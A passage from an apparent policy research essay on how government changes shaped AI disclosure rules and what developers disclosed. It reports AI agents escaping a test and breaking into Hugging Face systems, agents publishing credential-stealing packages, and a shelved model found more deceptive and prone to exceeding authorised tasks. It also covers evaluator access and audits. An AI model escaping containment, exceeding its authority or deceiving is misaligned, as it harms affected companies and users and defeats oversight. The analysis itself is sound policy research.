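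A change in the Commission president's priorities explains the cuts better than the arrival of a new Commission, because she had also led the previous one, which proposed both the AI Act and the liability directive. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a report she had commissioned that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The new Commission made competitiveness a central goal, and a more conservative Parliament made it easier to pursue.

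The EU was also under American pressure. Vice President Vance criticised European technology rules in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted the work programme that listed the liability directive for withdrawal. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* reports that the United States later barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, over the EU's law on digital platforms, and that the EU did not retaliate. But if the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have started by relaxing the duties on the most capable models, because most of their developers are American. Instead, it left those duties in place and delayed rules that burden many European manufacturers, banks and employers.

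Competitiveness explains that choice better, but not completely. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both sets of duties. The Commission refused, and later delayed only the duties for high-risk systems. The technical standards for complying with those duties were late, whereas a code of practice for the most capable models was ready that July. The Commission may therefore have been willing to delay some duties because of its competitiveness agenda, and may have chosen those for high-risk systems because the standards were late.

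The duty to report incidents survived, but it has large gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's wording may not have required the report.

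The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the harm to property might plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

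The Act may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model publicly during the incident. LawAI thinks the released model's involvement was the more natural reason for the Act to apply. An attack by internal models alone might have gone unreported. LawAI suggests clearer definitions and some protection from sanctions for companies that report.

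President Trump's repeal of the federal reporting duty did not end mandatory disclosure for American companies, because the EU AI Act covers them. The Act also allows European regulators to share some of what they learn with their American counterparts, so a future US administration could obtain reports from them that it had no general power to demand itself.

### Chinese rules without elections

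On 25 November 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for media that AI generates or alters. The rules required providers to label such media. They were a response to earlier technology such as deepfakes, since the regulator had published a draft in January and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the final version.

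The regulator released draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version that July. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats this as an example of a technology making regulation obsolete within months. Given the dates, ChatGPT is a likely cause of the 2023 rules. But "obsolete" is too strong, because the first set of rules remained in force and the 2023 rules rely on it for labelling.

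The regulator loosened its draft before finalizing the rules. The April draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the July rules asked them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The regulator also exempted models that companies did not offer to the public. Developers of services open to the public that could influence opinion still have to give the regulator a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. These duties resemble disclosure laws elsewhere, but they mainly cover political and social content, so a developer could comply fully without reporting that its model helps with biological weapons.

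Chinese policy continued to move both toward and away from AI regulation without a change of top leader. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. New labelling rules then took effect in September 2025. Xi Jinping was party leader throughout, having begun his third term in October 2022.

Kingdon's theory of policy streams relies partly on elections and free media, so it needs some changes to apply to China. In *Travelling Far and Wide*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) offer 16 hypotheses about how it would work in an autocracy. Where the media are heavily restricted, they expect officials and people close to the leader to raise problems, because journalists and campaigners have few ways to do so. They expect even a practical proposal to have little chance if the leader is unlikely to approve it.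 They expect policy windows to open when a problem threatens the regime, when senior personnel change, or when the "selectorate's mood" (the views of the people whose support keeps the leader in power) shifts.

The hypothesis most relevant to disclosure is that officials will report a problem more readily if the government's own policies did not cause it. A Chinese official could safely warn about ChatGPT, a foreign product that no Chinese regulator had approved. An official who had approved a domestic model would have a reason to conceal its failures, because reporting them would mean admitting a mistake. If the hypothesis is right, the country's leaders might not hear about a dangerous model even if a duty to report to the regulator worked as written.

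These hypotheses are difficult to test. An autocratic government can censor an event and ignore it, so researchers mostly see the problems it chose to address. Personnel changes are also so common that almost any policy change can be linked to one. Li Qiang became premier in March 2023, a month before the strict draft and four months before the looser final rules, so his appointment could be used to explain either. Herweg and colleagues present their hypotheses as a starting point and do not test them in the article.

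An earlier event may have influenced China's AI policy without attracting much public attention. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world at the board game Go. Chinese authorities reportedly banned live coverage of the match. Two months later, the State Council published a plan to make China the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee thinks that AlphaGo's victories influenced the plan's timing and ambition. If he is right, the victories mattered largely because of their effect on officials. Boine cautions that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, starting with Canada in March 2017.

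### What a handful of cases can establish

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose recording whether a rule is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. The table uses these categories to classify rules as they stood when the government changed.

| Place | Change of power | Developers' duties at that moment | What happened to them | What else changed |
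|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Labour replaced the Conservatives, July 2024; new Labour prime minister, 2026 | Advisory | Promised law did not appear; narrower powers proposed in October 2026 | Trump's return, copyright dispute, incidents of 2026 |
| Canada | Prime minister resigned, January 2025; same party won the election | Proposed | Died with the bill | Trade dispute with the US; bill already stuck |
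| South Korea | President impeached, December 2024; opposition won, June 2025 | Proposed at impeachment; enacted but not yet applicable at the election | In force January 2026, with fines deferred | Push for AI investment |
| European Union | Parliament moved right, June 2024; new Commission, December 2024 | Enacted but not yet applicable | Duties for the most capable models kept, high-risk duties delayed | Competitiveness agenda, late standards, US pressure |
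| China | No new top leader | In effect, mainly about content | More labelling and filing rules; general AI law left off the 2025 plan | ChatGPT, competition with the US |

New leaders who inherited a statute kept its main duties, while the laws promised or proposed in Britain and Canada did not pass. President Biden's executive order is a sixth case that fits this pattern, because President Trump could revoke it without Congress. But only two new governments in the table, those of South Korea and the EU, inherited a disclosure statute that they could have weakened. Even if new governments repealed half of all such statutes, there would be a one-in-four chance that both survived (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Countries that manage to pass a statute may also already have broader agreement on AI, which would protect the duties even if they were not in a statute.

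A few cases can disprove a general claim much more easily than they can establish one. Britain shows that a new governing party does not always change what developers must disclose, even when it has promised to. China shows that a government can add duties without changing its leader. To estimate how often new governments change disclosure rules, or by how much, researchers would need to study far more countries. Even four possible causes, each present or absent, would give 16 combinations, and six cases could cover at most six of them.

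The cases also influence one another. Within a few months, President Trump's election gave Britain a reason to delay its bill, led to a trade dispute with Canada, and put a critic of the EU's technology laws in office. Counting these as three separate reactions to domestic politics would overlook the American election as a partial cause of all three.

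## What AI developers disclosed as the politics changed

Governments have changed their AI rules often since 2023, but developers' disclosures have followed the politics only loosely. Some developers were already publishing safety documents late before President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025. California's disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026, had little visible effect on how openly companies described changes to their safety policies. Outside evaluators were already reviewing companies' internal evidence almost a year before September 2026, when warnings about AI multiplied ahead of the midterm elections.

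### Scoring companies for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' openness that researchers have repeated over several years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model, with one point for each yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then reply, and their replies raised their scores by about ten points on average.

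| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Companies' average disclosure scores rose under President Biden and fell under Trump, but much of this comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time and published new information on almost 17 questions each. For 2025 the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others harder. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that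 disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

The differences between companies don't fit the repeal well either. The largest drop was at Mistral, a French company, whose score fell by 37 points. Meta's fell by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report, which may have lowered its score, although Anthropic stopped too and lost only five points. Some companies did withdraw information, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The duty that Trump repealed had required confidential reports to the government, so even a perfect index of public documents would not have captured the end of those reports.

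The index is more useful for showing what companies choose to publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability scores help sell a model, while a risk report may expose the company to lawsuits.

The index records whether a company published an answer, not whether it left out its worst test result, so a company can score highly without being candid about danger. IBM scored 95, but it said one of its models cost $10 million to build, far less than frontier developers spend, and a company with less capable models has fewer alarming results to hide. Published information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, an AI agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average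 of 13 questions per company.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made since July 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest at 13. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague.

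A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its models well, say nothing about it and score zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A high score can also mislead. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They also had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not tell which practices companies adopted because of the commitments.

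Their evidence ends three weeks before Trump repealed Biden's order, which makes it a good baseline. Scoring the same companies on the same 30 questions at the end of 2025 and 2026 would show whether they retreated. One partial comparison suggests they did not retreat on everything. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protected their models from theft. Wan and colleagues credit their index for some of this, because it led some companies to publish new information. The two lists of companies also differ, but the result still makes a general turn to secrecy after January 2025 seem unlikely.

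### Rewriting the promises

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each company had told readers what it changed. The main measure is:

silent share = (S + P) / M

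M is the number of changes that alter a commitment in a way that matters, such as loosening a threshold. S is the number of these changes that the company leaves out of its account of the revision. P is the number for which the company names only the subject, without saying what changed or in which direction.

The most important revision was Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened such commitments, but of the 86 changes counted, it didn't mention 27 and only hinted at another 31, which together make up 67 percent. For example, it didn't mention that it had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic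 had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but it did not do so for this one.

Anthropic was not unusual in leaving changes unmentioned. Across the eight revisions for which companies published some account, they did not mention 64 percent of the changed commitments. They left out 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The overall share falls to 49 percent when counting changed sections of a document instead of changed commitments. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently.

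Zhu's study is the closest thing to a public audit of compliance with California's law, which requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no compliance to audit yet. The share of changes made silently was 60 percent in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent in the five afterwards. Even if every change were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the law may have made no difference. It does not require companies to list each change.

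The law did influence what some companies wrote. Anthropic issued the first version of a separate compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, and the framework's promise about future updates follows the statute almost word for word. But Anthropic has since withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check its list of changes against them. xAI made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. If California counts xAI as a large developer, the lack of an account is hard to reconcile with the duty to justify such changes.

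A disclosure law might even encourage weaker promises, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far. Before the law took effect, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 percent afterwards.

Competition is the most direct explanation for Anthropic's decision on pausing, since a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Politics may have contributed by making it seem unlikely that a federal law would bind those rivals. A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean less disclosure. Anthropic prepared a detailed risk report that same month, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

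### Late system cards and unreleased models

After Trump returned to office, several developers released models without a system card, the document describing a model's risks, or published one weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, under Biden, and waited almost three months to publish the system card, so the change of president can't be the only reason for late documents. Competition to release models quickly gives companies a reason to delay documentation under any government.

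Developers say even less about models they use only internally. Charnock and colleagues collected some of their public statements. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic wrote that its staff had widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development and that the model had made them four times as productive on average. Such statements also advertise the product, and they omit how long the models work without supervision and how many of their changes a person checks. Most of these omissions are legal because neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies must tell the public about internal use.

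Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's admission was more candid than most system cards because it disclosed bad news. But the company had less to lose by admitting flaws in a model that nobody could buy, and the decision to shelve it made OpenAI look careful the day before its leader signed the White House Accord.

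### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator with enough access can see what a company leaves out of its documents. METR lists a review of an Anthropic risk report that it published in October 2025. For another review in March 2026, it received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their internal models and to the raw text in which a model works through a problem. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

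Outside evaluators gained deeper access that autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" to check the company's safety practices and report incidents, in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive this access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

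METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that something is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. They could see more of the important evidence in the spring report, but that report dealt with the risk of models misbehaving, and evidence about that is probably worth less to a competitor than methods for speeding up research.

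Companies wanted more control over independent reviews than their public promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. The companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

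Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, as METR acknowledges. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators. METR has no authority of its own over Anthropic, as Gyges says, but it did tell its readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator eager to please the company would probably have played down that removal.

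After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. California's law did not require the company to report the breach.

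Goyal and colleagues also tested what auditors need. They trained small AI systems to act as auditors and varied how much each could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Extra queries and larger auditing systems helped more than a view inside the model when the task was to measure how differently the model treated two groups of people. The view inside mattered most in another test, where the developer sometimes passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The audited models in both tests were small and simple. If the result holds for frontier models, evaluators who suspect a company of faking a model's answers can't make up for not seeing inside the model by running more queries.

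### Competition, lawsuits and other explanations

The new access in autumn 2026 is the best evidence that public attention affects disclosure. Anthropic's announcement cites both its September promise and the White House Accord. But attention probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's essay. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Models had also started breaking into other companies' systems that summer, which gave developers a reason to want outside scrutiny regardless of what voters thought.

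What companies keep secret can suggest why they keep it secret. Competition should lead them to hide their methods and use of computing power, and Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions to METR's report. Casper and colleagues point out that before 2020, developers broadly shared the code and methods behind most leading AI systems. Companies became more secretive as their products became valuable, and they started doing so before any of the political changes considered here.

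Lawsuits better explain why companies disclose little about their training data. In the 2025 transparency index, companies answered only 15 percent of the questions on the size and make-up of their data, the lowest share for any major topic. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), the civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and a developer might rationally accept it to avoid greater liability under copyright or privacy law.

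A stock-market listing can push a company toward both disclosure and secrecy. The prospectus has to warn investors about serious risks, but a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation also has more valuable secrets to protect. Pressure from staff is harder to trace because arguments inside companies rarely become public. Some of the employees who signed the July statement on slowing automated AI development may also have pressed for more openness at work.

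More capable models are the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because they give companies more to disclose. Researchers could deal with this by measuring what share of its important findings a company makes public:

disclosure rate = important findings published / important findings known to the company

If a developer publishes eight of the ten alarming results it knows of before an election, and ten of 20 a year later, its system cards get longer even though its disclosure rate falls from 80 to 50 percent. Outsiders can't calculate this rate because they don't know how many alarming results the developer knows of. Embedded evaluators could estimate it without revealing the findings, and METR already publishes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

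Evaluators could then compare the rate for findings that would help a competitor with the rate for findings that would only embarrass the company. Stronger competition should mainly lower the first rate, while a weaker threat of regulation should lower both. Evaluators could also compare developers above and below $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's strictest duties. A state law should affect the larger companies more, while a change in Washington should affect both groups.

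Evaluators would have to start counting disclosures before January 2027, when New York's law takes effect and Democrats take control of Congress. The law largely repeats the duties in California's, so if large and small developers both disclosed more that month, the new Congress would be a more likely cause than the new law.
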